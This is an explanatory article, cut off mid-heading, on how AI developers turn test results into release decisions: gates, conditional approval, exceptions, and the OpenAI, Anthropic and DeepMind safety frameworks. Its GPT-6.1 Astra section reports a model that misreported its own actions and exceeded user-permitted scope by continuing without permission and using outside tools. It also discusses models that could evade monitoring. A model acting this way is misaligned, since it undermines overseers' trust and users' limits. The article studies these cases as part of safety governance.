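# Conditional approval and exceptions in AI deployment decisions

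## How test results become a decision to release a model

A deployment decision is a developer's choice about who may use an AI model it has trained, in what form and under what limits. A developer may release a model to the public, offer it to a few customers with some features switched off, or withhold it, and it may do all of these with one model in the same week. Developers base these decisions on tests, but most disagreement about AI releases concerns how developers should get from test results to a decision.

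### What developers test

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. Safety evaluations focus on dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that itself tests models, lists the most common as helping to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and doing AI research at the level of a human expert. Test methods vary with the ability being measured. To gauge biological risk from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions. Testers will underestimate a model if they prompt it badly or deny it tools that an attacker would have, so seven of the twelve policies include some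 commitment to draw out the model's full ability.

The developer compares the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests, an identity check on users, or protection of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it.

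Safeguards need their own test, called a *safeguard evaluation*, which measures how well they work, usually against people trying to get around them. Some developers set a numerical threshold. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, makes release depend on the model answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Under Amazon's policy, the company evaluates the model again with the safeguards in place. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for the tested safeguards.

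All of this evidence is used at a *release gate*, a point a model may not pass until someone has reviewed specified evidence and made a decision.

### Why the model alone is the wrong thing to approve

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for getting from evidence to authorisation, argues that a release decision approves a *configured system* rather than the model alone. This system includes the model and the prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards it runs with. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) gives a simple example. The same language model can run an assistant that only reads records or an agent with authority to change them, and an evaluation of the model by itself cannot justify deploying either.

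Some elementary probability makes the reason plain. Srivastava writes the expected loss from a technical failure as a product of three terms,

$$E[\text{loss}] = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{harm}],$$

with every term taken for one particular configuration. A test of the bare model bears mainly on the first term. Whether a wrong answer turns into a wrong payment depends on what the model can touch and on what stands in the way, and these belong to the configuration. Misuse follows another path, because a model that obeys a criminal has not malfunctioned at all. For that case Srivastava multiplies the probability of an attempt, the probability that the attempt succeeds against the safeguards, and the severity of a success. The safeguards again enter the sum directly.

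One experiment suggests that an AI agent's configuration can matter more than the strength of its model. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, ran agents built on three Llama models of increasing strength through 10,000 test turns in healthcare and finance. Half of the turns used weak instructions, loosely specified tools and few guardrails, and the other half used a much more careful set-up. The strongest model failed on 49 per cent of turns in the poor set-up and 0.8 per cent in the careful one. The middle model failed on 0.5 per cent in the careful set-up, far less often than the strongest model in the poor one. The weakest model still failed on 52 per cent of turns in the careful set-up, down from 98 per cent. These rates do not predict failures in ordinary use, because the test turns were designed to provoke failure. Language models also scored the answers, and Bousetouane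 works at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the testing tool. Still, the effect is large enough that its direction is probably right.

### The three basic outcomes

In its simplest form, a gate has three possible outcomes. *Unconditional approval* lets the developer deploy the model for its intended use, with no restrictions beyond the developer's ordinary rules. *Conditional approval* allows deployment only under stated limits, such as certain users, features, safeguards or dates. *Refusal* means the developer may not deploy the model in the form proposed, though another form may still be approved.

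A hypothetical example shows how one model can receive all three. Suppose a developer trains a model called Larch, which breaks into 31 of 50 practice networks when its safeguards are off. The developer's policy sets the capability threshold for cyberattacks at 20, so Larch must have strong safeguards.

The developer first considers a chat product in which Larch has no tools and a classifier stops requests for working attacks. Before testing, the developer decided to tolerate a success rate of at most 1 per cent for people trying to evade the classifier. Hired attackers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, which is just enough, by a calculation given below, to put the plausible rate under 1 per cent. The developer approves the chat product for the general public. The approval is unconditional even though a classifier is running, because the developer tested and approved the classifier as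 part of the system and no user has to meet any special requirement.

Security firms want the help that the classifier blocks, since they look for weaknesses in order to repair them. For these firms, the developer proposes a version of Larch with a looser classifier and an environment for running code. The evasion test is of little use for this version because it is meant to provide the dangerous ability. The developer gives it a conditional approval, which lasts 90 days, requires full logging, and covers only firms whose identity and business the developer has verified, for work on networks they have permission to test.

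Finally, researchers ask to download the weights and run the model on their own machines. Anyone who held the weights could remove the classifier and retrain the model until it stopped refusing. METR points out that deployment safeguards work only while the weights stay securely in the developer's possession. The capability result is still 31 networks out of 50, as it was for the earlier proposals, but the developer can no longer rely on safeguards to reduce the risk, so it refuses the request.

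Software teams have begun to write verdicts like these into code for lower-stakes decisions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that runs an agent through simulations and returns Approved if it passes at least 95 per cent, Rejected if it passes fewer than 80 per cent, and Conditional in between. The name "Conditional" is a little misleading, because the agent may not run, even under limits, until a person with sufficient authority has reviewed it. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) calls a similar middle verdict Hold, which is more accurate. A middle verdict can thus mean either that someone has approved a system with limits or that nobody has decided yet, and readers of a published scale have to check which meaning applies.

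A release decision based on a pass rate can also overlook how serious the failures are. An agent that passes 96 per cent of its tests might have leaked a customer's data in every test it failed. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, addresses this by applying its rules in a fixed order. If there are no measurements, the verdict is "not evaluable". Next, any failure on a list of critical ones, such as exposed personal data or secrets, blocks the case regardless of its other results. Lesser failures send the case to manual review, and only a case with none of these problems goes forward.

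### Result, assessment and decision

Srivastava insists on keeping three separate records that people tend to confuse. The *test result* contains the counts and traces from the test. The *evidence assessment* records what those counts establish about each claim, using one of four statuses: supported (within stated bounds), refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A passed test does not by itself change a claim's status. The *deployment decision* is also separate, since a supported claim does not authorise anything by itself, and it states what the developer may now do, on whose authority and until when.

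The difference between a result and an assessment is partly arithmetic. If a system survives *n* independent attempts without a failure, its true failure rate may still be above zero, and the upper bound on that rate at confidence level *c* is

$$1-(1-c)^{1/n}.$$

At 95 per cent confidence, getting the upper bound on the failure rate below 10 per cent takes 29 trials without a failure. Getting it below 1 per cent takes 299, and below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Larch's figure of 300 attempts came from this calculation. The formula assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of real use, but determined attackers have every reason to create different conditions.

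Srivastava works through an invented customer-service agent that can pay refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server stops any refund over the limit, whatever the model outputs. Testers force 25 over-limit attempts, and none goes through. The claim is still unresolved, because on the slightly stricter two-sided interval that Srivastava uses, the failure rate could be as high as 13.7 per cent, above the 10 per cent maximum fixed before the test. Srivastava's rules forbid treating an unresolved claim as safe.

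The company then adds a separate authorisation service, and an independent reviewer runs 60 forced attempts, again with no completed refund. The bound drops to 6 per cent, and the claim is now supported. The agent still does not get a full release, because there is no evidence from production-like conditions for a further claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed. Instead, it gets a pilot on 5 per cent of customer tickets for 30 days.

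### Finer scales

Three outcomes are not many for a process in which systems may be sent back for repair, held for a senior signature or withdrawn after release. Several authors proposed longer scales in 2026, which correspond only roughly to one another. Srivastava uses five *dispositions*: deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate and stop. Bousetouane uses four *readiness bands*. Alsayed's *Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (2026) uses five *states*, although its running text also lists six with somewhat different names.

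| What it means for the system | Srivastava | Bousetouane | Alsayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May run within its intended use | Deploy | Ready | Deployable |
| May run under added limits | Restrict | Ready with caveats | Restricted |
| Needs a further review or a higher authority | Escalate | no equivalent | Reassessment required; Escalated governance |
| May not go forward until repaired | Remediate | Not ready; Blocked | Blocked |
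| Must come out of use | Stop | no equivalent | Blocked |

Srivastava's scale defines most carefully what a restriction has to achieve. Where a serious harm remains possible, a Restrict decision must name a tested control, outside the model, that keeps the harm from reaching people. Limiting the number of users does not count, since it makes the harm rarer without preventing it. In the refund example, the 5 per cent pilot satisfies the rule because of the authorisation service and a second control on access to customer accounts; the 5 per cent limit only reduces the pilot's scale. Escalate is useful when the person at the gate lacks the authority to decide, and it allows no operation beyond what someone has already authorised.

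Nobody has tested whether any of this leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges that the refund agent is fictional, that the software checks show only that code follows the written rules, and that the seven hypotheses set out for validation have not yet been studied.

Bousetouane's bands have been tested on a small scale. Each agent receives four scores from 0 to 100, for its behaviour, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence, and its governance (whether someone owns the agent, monitors it and can roll it back). The index is the geometric mean of the four scores, so a single low score pulls it down further than it would an ordinary average. An agent is Ready at 85 or above and Ready with caveats from 65 up to 85. Certain defects, such as a critical safety failure or a prohibited use, are *hard blocks* that keep the final score below 65 however good the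 other results are.

Bousetouane computed the index for twelve configurations from one set of traps and then gave each configuration a ten-turn exam on different traps. All six blocked configurations failed the exam and all three Ready ones passed. For a randomly chosen pair of one failing and one passing configuration, the index ranks the two correctly about 98 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half. Of the three configurations that were Ready with caveats, two failed. Two of the three had the same score of 80. One, a weak model with excellent documentation and controls, failed, while the other, a capable model with mediocre documentation and controls, passed. The score therefore did not distinguish these two agents in the band where a developer has to decide about conditional approval. Three cases are too few to settle much, however, and Bousetouane did not test the restrictions required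 for that band.

The same figures provide little evidence about hard blocks. All six blocked configurations scored below 57 before any cap applied, so the cap had no effect. Bousetouane credits the cap with raising the ranking accuracy from 0.97 to 0.98, but the published scores cannot account for that gain.

Alsayed's scale grew out of work on fairness in facial recognition. Its score combines disagreement between measures of fairness, gaps in error rates between demographic groups, and the sensitivity of the results to the cut-off at which the system declares a match or a classification. When Alsayed applied the scale to earlier results from a facial-recognition model, raising the cut-off from 0.20 to 0.90 moved the assigned state through the whole scale, from Blocked to Deployable, so this one configuration setting decided the outcome.

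This is weak validation. Alsayed assigned states to existing results, with no later deployment to show whether the states were right. The weights in the score came from judgement, and no single set of positive weights reproduces all three scores that Alsayed reports for the original model and two attempts to repair it. The names of the states may be worth borrowing, but it is too early to base any decisions on the numbers.

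### Conditions and exceptions

In a conditional approval, the *condition* is part of an approval that the rules allow. An *exception* is a recorded decision to proceed even though a rule of the gate has not been met. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same release terms, such as letting a few customers use a powerful system under close watch, so one has to read the rule to tell them apart.

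For Larch's security version, the developer must verify a firm before giving it access. A verified firm that works under logging for 90 days is meeting conditions. If the head of product gives another firm two weeks of access for an urgent problem while its verification is half finished, that release is an exception. Stricter logging and a limit of five users would make it narrower than the ordinary release, but it would still be an exception because the developer has not completed the required check. Extra limits may make an exception wiser, but they do not supply the missing evidence, and under Srivastava's rules an exception does not change the status of any claim.

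Whether a decision counts as an exception depends on how much discretion the developer has written into its policy. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR excerpts, treats security for a model's weights as acceptable if it reaches the recommended level, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". A decision to go ahead below the recommended level can therefore comply with the framework. The same decision would be an exception under a policy that required the recommended level. A developer with few exceptions may therefore be following strict rules, or its rules may be so loose that it rarely needs to break them.

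### The developers' frameworks and the disputes about them

The policies that contain these rules date from 2023, when METR introduced the idea and the first company piloted such a policy that September. These policies, now often called *frontier safety frameworks*, link severe risks, evaluations, safeguards and deployment decisions for a developer's most capable models. Early versions could have simple rules. OpenAI's original framework, as quoted in the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison, allowed deployment only of models whose risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions under which the company would halt a planned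 deployment.

People who accept the need for a gate still disagree about how to run it. Some think thresholds set in advance should decide, so that a developer cannot loosen the standard once it has a finished model to sell. Others would base the decision on a written argument about overall risk, which can include evidence that nobody anticipated when setting thresholds. A more permissive view is that developers should try limiting access to a model before withholding it altogether, as in Larch's security version. Still others want an outside body, rather than the developer, to make the final decision on releases. In particular, these groups disagree about whether test results can show that a model has not crossed a threshold, who may grant an exception and within what limits, and whether an approval still holds after the developer updates the model.

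## The view that thresholds set in advance should decide

Supporters of fixed thresholds want developers to write down, before testing, which safeguards each level of dangerous ability requires, and then to follow those rules whatever the results. By the time results arrive, a developer has usually spent heavily on the model and may have promised customers a release date. People in that position can find reasons to accept almost any result.

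A developer can still change a written rule, but it has to revise a public document, which is harder than interpreting an unclear result in its own favour. Outsiders can also check the decision against the rule. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue this for *risk tolerance*, the greatest risk a company is prepared to accept. A company that never states its tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it loosens. Strong safeguards also take time to build, and a developer that knows in advance which ability will require them can start work before it has a model that needs them.

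### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. It covers only *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for an ability only if it can measure the ability and sees a plausible way for it to lead to such harm. The harm must also be one that existing tools don't allow, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities met these tests in April 2025, and each has two levels, *High* and *Critical*. An ability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented route.

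| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
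| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months |

OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity to outside users until the safeguards against misuse meet a stated standard. It must also have matching security controls while developing the model. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning that the model pursues ends its developer did not intend, before using it on a large scale inside the company. These are required because a model that can break into hardened systems and act alone for long periods might defeat the monitoring OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk. For a model that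 reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only the security controls.

At the Critical level, the duties begin during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. As of April 2025, the company had not written a safeguard standard for that level, so the rule for all three abilities is to "halt further development" until it has specified one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the framework, describes how test results lead to a decision. Staff first write a report on whether the model has crossed a threshold. A second report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. An internal safety group reviews both and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides. The threshold determines whether the model needs special safeguards, but people must still judge whether those safeguards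 "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Some of the thresholds are harder to reinterpret than others. The biology row uses a fixed baseline by comparing models with 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each new model with the best tools then on sale, including its own previous model, every release might add only a little and none might ever cross the threshold. "Reasonably hardened" gives much less protection, since two honest testers could disagree about whether a practice network fits the description. The second Critical test for self-improvement is concrete, with OpenAI giving the example of an advance as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in only four weeks. But the company can confirm such a pace only after several months of it, and by then it would already have built the models that the threshold is meant to hold back. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with the superhuman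 research scientist, which should give an earlier signal but is harder to define.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber risk.

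Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI said some training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while a significant number of jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and restarted one on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in its post *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It launched the model that month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI lists protections that include encrypting saved copies of the model, monitoring everything it does, and running an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

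Whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly depends on the order of events. The rule requires a halt when a model is at the Critical level. OpenAI stopped part of the work when it only suspected that Astra had reached that level, and it had new safeguards in place by the time it confirmed this. The rule seems to have had an effect, because a developer without a Critical threshold would have had less reason to hold back expensive training runs. But OpenAI attributes one two-week pause in training to a security incident involving other models, so the threshold does not explain all of the delay.

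The episode also exposes a gap in the framework. OpenAI had set the threshold more than a year earlier, but it worked out the matching safeguards only when it had a model close to that threshold. If a halt lasts only until the company specifies a safeguard standard, the company can end the halt by specifying one, and it chooses how demanding that standard is. Supporters of advance rules can reasonably reply that a company should write the safeguard standard when it writes the threshold, as OpenAI had done for High but not for Critical.

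OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's reason, which was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document much of which dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. OpenAI appears not to have published a finished rewrite by the end of November 2026, so the April 2025 text remains the published rule. A company that revises its thresholds just as its models reach them invites the suspicion that it is weakening them. The changes announced so far add requirements, but outsiders will need to compare the new text with the old one to confirm that the thresholds have not been weakened.

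### Anthropic's two grounds for deployment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) came closer to a mechanical rule. It pairs each capability threshold with a set of protections called an *AI Safety Level (ASL) standard*. ASL-2 was the baseline for every model the company had when it wrote the policy. ASL-3 is more demanding. Its deployment standard requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security standard requires strong protection against theft of the model weights by non-state attackers.

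Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo full testing. A model counted as notably more capable if it showed at least a fourfold gain in *effective compute*, a measure of computing power that also accounts for better training methods, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests. Otherwise, Anthropic ran a comprehensive assessment to determine whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold even after improvements outsiders could be expected to make.

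The company could then deploy the model on either of two grounds:

1. The model's abilities were far enough below every threshold for ASL-2 to remain appropriate.
2. The model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place and had tested again to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4.

A model that satisfied neither ground had to wait or receive interim protections that reduced its risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Doubt therefore led to stronger safeguards, which removed much of the temptation to leave an awkward result unresolved.

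A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. The next threshold was substantial help to a state's weapons programme. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for models that reached it, but had not yet written that standard. Two further thresholds concerned AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would then need ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had found the risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Even this rule-based policy therefore relied on argument where Anthropic did not know what safeguard to prescribe.

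Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stated no level of hacking ability that would trigger stronger protections. Anthropic said that the right threshold and safeguards for cyberattacks were not yet clear, and that it would keep assessing the ability. About a year later, hacking was the first ability to reach the top of OpenAI's scale. Rules set in advance work only for dangers that a company has managed to describe. In February 2026, Anthropic moved to a different kind of policy that relies more on written arguments about overall risk.

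Google DeepMind's framework deals with another weakness of fixed thresholds, which is that a model may cross one between two rounds of testing. Its testers set an *alert threshold* below the dangerous level, at a point from which a model might reach that level before the next test. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company must examine it more closely and plan a response, but the alert does not block release. Anthropic's requirement that a model be "sufficiently" far below a threshold serves a similar purpose, but an alert set at a definite score leaves less room for argument about how far is enough.

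### Floors, averages and hard blocks

Developers usually have several results to combine, and the rule for combining them matters as much as the thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, each ability counts separately. A model that reaches High for cybersecurity needs the cybersecurity safeguards even if its biology result is reassuring. This is a *minimum-threshold rule*, which requires every result to meet its own minimum.

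Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, sets out such a rule formally. The proposal is for a certificate that would license one deployment of an AI system, in one place and for one purpose. The system receives five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control (how reliably people can override it or shut it down) and auditability (the quality of its records). If $s_i$ is the score in one of these areas and $\tau_i$ is the floor that a regulator has set there, the rule amounts to

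$$\text{approve only if } s_i \ge \tau_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Saparning's analogy is with an aircraft that is mechanically sound but may not fly because its papers are not in order. A simple example shows what would go wrong if good results could compensate for bad ones. Suppose a system scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.92 for resistance to misuse, 0.97 for record-keeping and 0.60 for control, and suppose the floor is 0.75. The average is

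$$\frac{0.95+0.92+0.97+0.60}{4}=0.86,$$

which looks comfortable. Under a minimum-threshold rule, the system fails because operators cannot shut it down reliably enough. Under a rule that only the average must reach 0.75, the control score could fall as low as 0.16 before anyone had to stop the release. The geometric mean, which Bousetouane's index uses, helps less than one might hope. In this case it is about 0.84, and it would stay above 0.75 until the control score fell below about 0.37.

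For uses that affect human safety, critical infrastructure or national security, Saparning also requires the lower end of the score's confidence interval to clear the floor. If a shutdown control works in 40 of 50 trials, it scores 0.80, but the lower end of its 95 per cent Wilson interval is about 0.67, and the system fails. If it works in 400 of 500 trials, the score is the same, but the lower end rises to about 0.76, and the system passes. This gives the developer a reason to run more tests, since a system can fail because it had too few trials.

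Minimum-threshold rules also refuse some systems that deserve to pass. Suppose a system meets all five thresholds, but each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that the system fails at least one is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23 per cent. Each added threshold raises that figure. The extra refusals may be justified for a hospital or a power grid. For low-risk administrative uses, Saparning allows weighted averages, provided the policy states the formula beforehand.

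Saparning's proposal also has a hard block that no score can outweigh. At the start, the system automatically checks whether all the required evidence exists and is unaltered. If anything is missing, the AI system cannot be approved, and the policy determines whether it is denied or sent to a person for review. Developers use hard blocks in training as well as at release. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says staff cannot continue their work until training runs meet the new requirements, however long that takes.

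The principle of setting thresholds in advance is sounder than Saparning's specification of it. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, and externality as the size of the effects on third parties. Taken literally, these definitions would give a more dangerous system higher scores on both and help it meet the minimums, so the two scales must be reversed, though the paper never states this. The formula also produces only approval or denial, while the text adds a third outcome, approval with conditions, without a rule for when it applies. The paper contains no trial of the scoring system on a real deployment.

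Saparning does recognise a further difficulty with fixed floors. Once a product needs a certain score to go on sale, developers will train it to achieve that score. Saparning proposes using several floors, demanding evidence behind each, and letting regulators tighten the thresholds when they detect gaming. Tightening a threshold is compatible with fixing rules in advance only if the new threshold applies to later decisions and not to the current one.

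### How firm the published rules are

The argument that outsiders can check a rule holds only if the rule is definite enough to check. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, tested whether this was true of twelve companies' frameworks. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Firm commitments earned more than discretionary ones, so "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, then two more reviewed every score for consistency.

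The scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Area | Median | Best company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
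| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The second row, which covers how companies define the risk they would tolerate, bears most directly on fixed thresholds. It has the lowest top score of the four rows, with no company reaching 25 per cent. Many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Companies could improve their governance scores a great deal by copying one another, but copying would help less with thresholds because even the best available wording is weak.

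Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and they scored only companies' written commitments. A company may do better in private than its framework suggests, or it may break its commitments. The researchers note, for example, that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. The scores also depend on judgement. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, while Stelling and colleagues placed Meta slightly ahead because its written commitments are more explicit. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and the researchers disclose this connection. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which the company has since replaced.

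More importantly, the study cannot show that advance rules make releases safer. Companies score higher for specifying things beforehand, so a high score partly reflects agreement with the researchers about what a good policy looks like. Nobody has yet compared the scores with what the companies' models later did. The study does show that most published rules are too loose for an outsider to predict a decision from them.

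It also reports a case in which a company dropped its draft thresholds. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, of August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of cyber ability. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds for that reason, but advance rules are supposed to prevent this sort of change, and here they did not. The draft did make the change visible. The researchers found other frameworks whose commitments had weakened in revision, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons, so that readers can tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment.

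Law could make the rules harder to abandon. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines may also encourage companies to make vague commitments, because it is easier to show that a company broke a commitment to a precise number than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

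### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI had meant to put the model into ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. Most of the public details come from an interview that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave to *The Wall Street Journal*.

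According to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. One failing, described by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, was that in tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. The other concerned what OpenAI calls *scope authorisation*, or keeping to the actions a user has permitted. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

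The second failing had commercial appeal because an agent that pushes past obstacles finishes more work, but such an agent is also more likely to push past a limit that the user meant to keep. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Jain said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off, and concluded that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users.

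The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI but don't name the person or committee that made it. GPT-6 Astra had already launched. Two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had come out the week before the announcement (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), but nothing suggests that OpenAI offered them as substitutes. The company kept the underlying model and planned to find out what had caused the decline and continue refining the model, and later versions of GPT-6 may use this work. OpenAI therefore refused one version of a product, in the form proposed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

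No published threshold seems to have produced this refusal. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and neither reported failing falls under any of them. The closest match is a tendency to undermine safeguards through deception, which appears on a secondary list of abilities that OpenAI was still studying. For a model already at High or Critical, the framework requires the safeguards to withstand this tendency, but it sets no level of deception at which OpenAI must withhold the model. Jain's "bar" may have been a number that OpenAI fixed before the tests, or a judgement that staff reached after seeing the results. The public record does not show which, though the talk of a trade-off suggests that judgement played a large part.

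The contrast with GPT-6 Astra is a problem for the view that published thresholds should decide. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reached the highest level in its framework, with stronger safeguards, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which failed on matters for which the framework has no threshold. The two decisions are consistent, since a classifier or an identity check can reduce misuse by outsiders but does little about a model that misreports its own actions. Still, the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra came from the part of the process that outsiders could not see. OpenAI made it on the eve of its annual developer conference, when the pressure to release must have been considerable, so a company can evidently resist that pressure without a published rule.

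A defender of thresholds can reply that an unpublished threshold protects nobody in later decisions, because no outsider can tell whether GPT-6 Astra would have met it or what a later version will have to score. OpenAI could quite easily publish a rule that fits this case, for example that a new model may not do worse than the one it replaces on named tests of honesty and scope. The rule would need a margin for chance, since if a company ran twenty such tests on two equally safe models, the newer one would probably score slightly worse on about half of them. The accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra do not give the size of its declines, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have fallen within a sensible margin.

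### Thresholds that several companies share

A company that holds back a model loses ground to competitors that do not, so it always has a reason to weaken its own thresholds. OpenAI's leaders now want companies to set some thresholds together. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki called on developers to agree on common measures of AI progress and on how monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Such an agreement would fill the gap that Astra exposed, because companies would have to define the safeguards when they set the threshold.

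Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed as a starting point that the first threshold depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. To place models on a common scale, the company suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and does not require a new test for every danger. But it depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to standardise both. It also measures general skill at prediction, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they can break into a network or how reliably they would disclose having done so.

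OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the proposal, accepts that some judgement is inevitable. Developers could agree on a perplexity figure to two decimal places and still disagree about whether a company's monitoring was reliable enough for the company to proceed.

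## The view that a written argument about overall risk should decide

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic bases the decision on a judgement that the developer defends in writing. The developer explains why the total risk from its models is acceptable, considering their abilities, the safeguards and the likely attackers together, and publishes the argument so that others can look for flaws in it. Crossing a capability threshold now means that the argument needs more care, but no longer decides whether a model may go ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, has publicly defended this approach.

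### Why Anthropic stopped relying on thresholds

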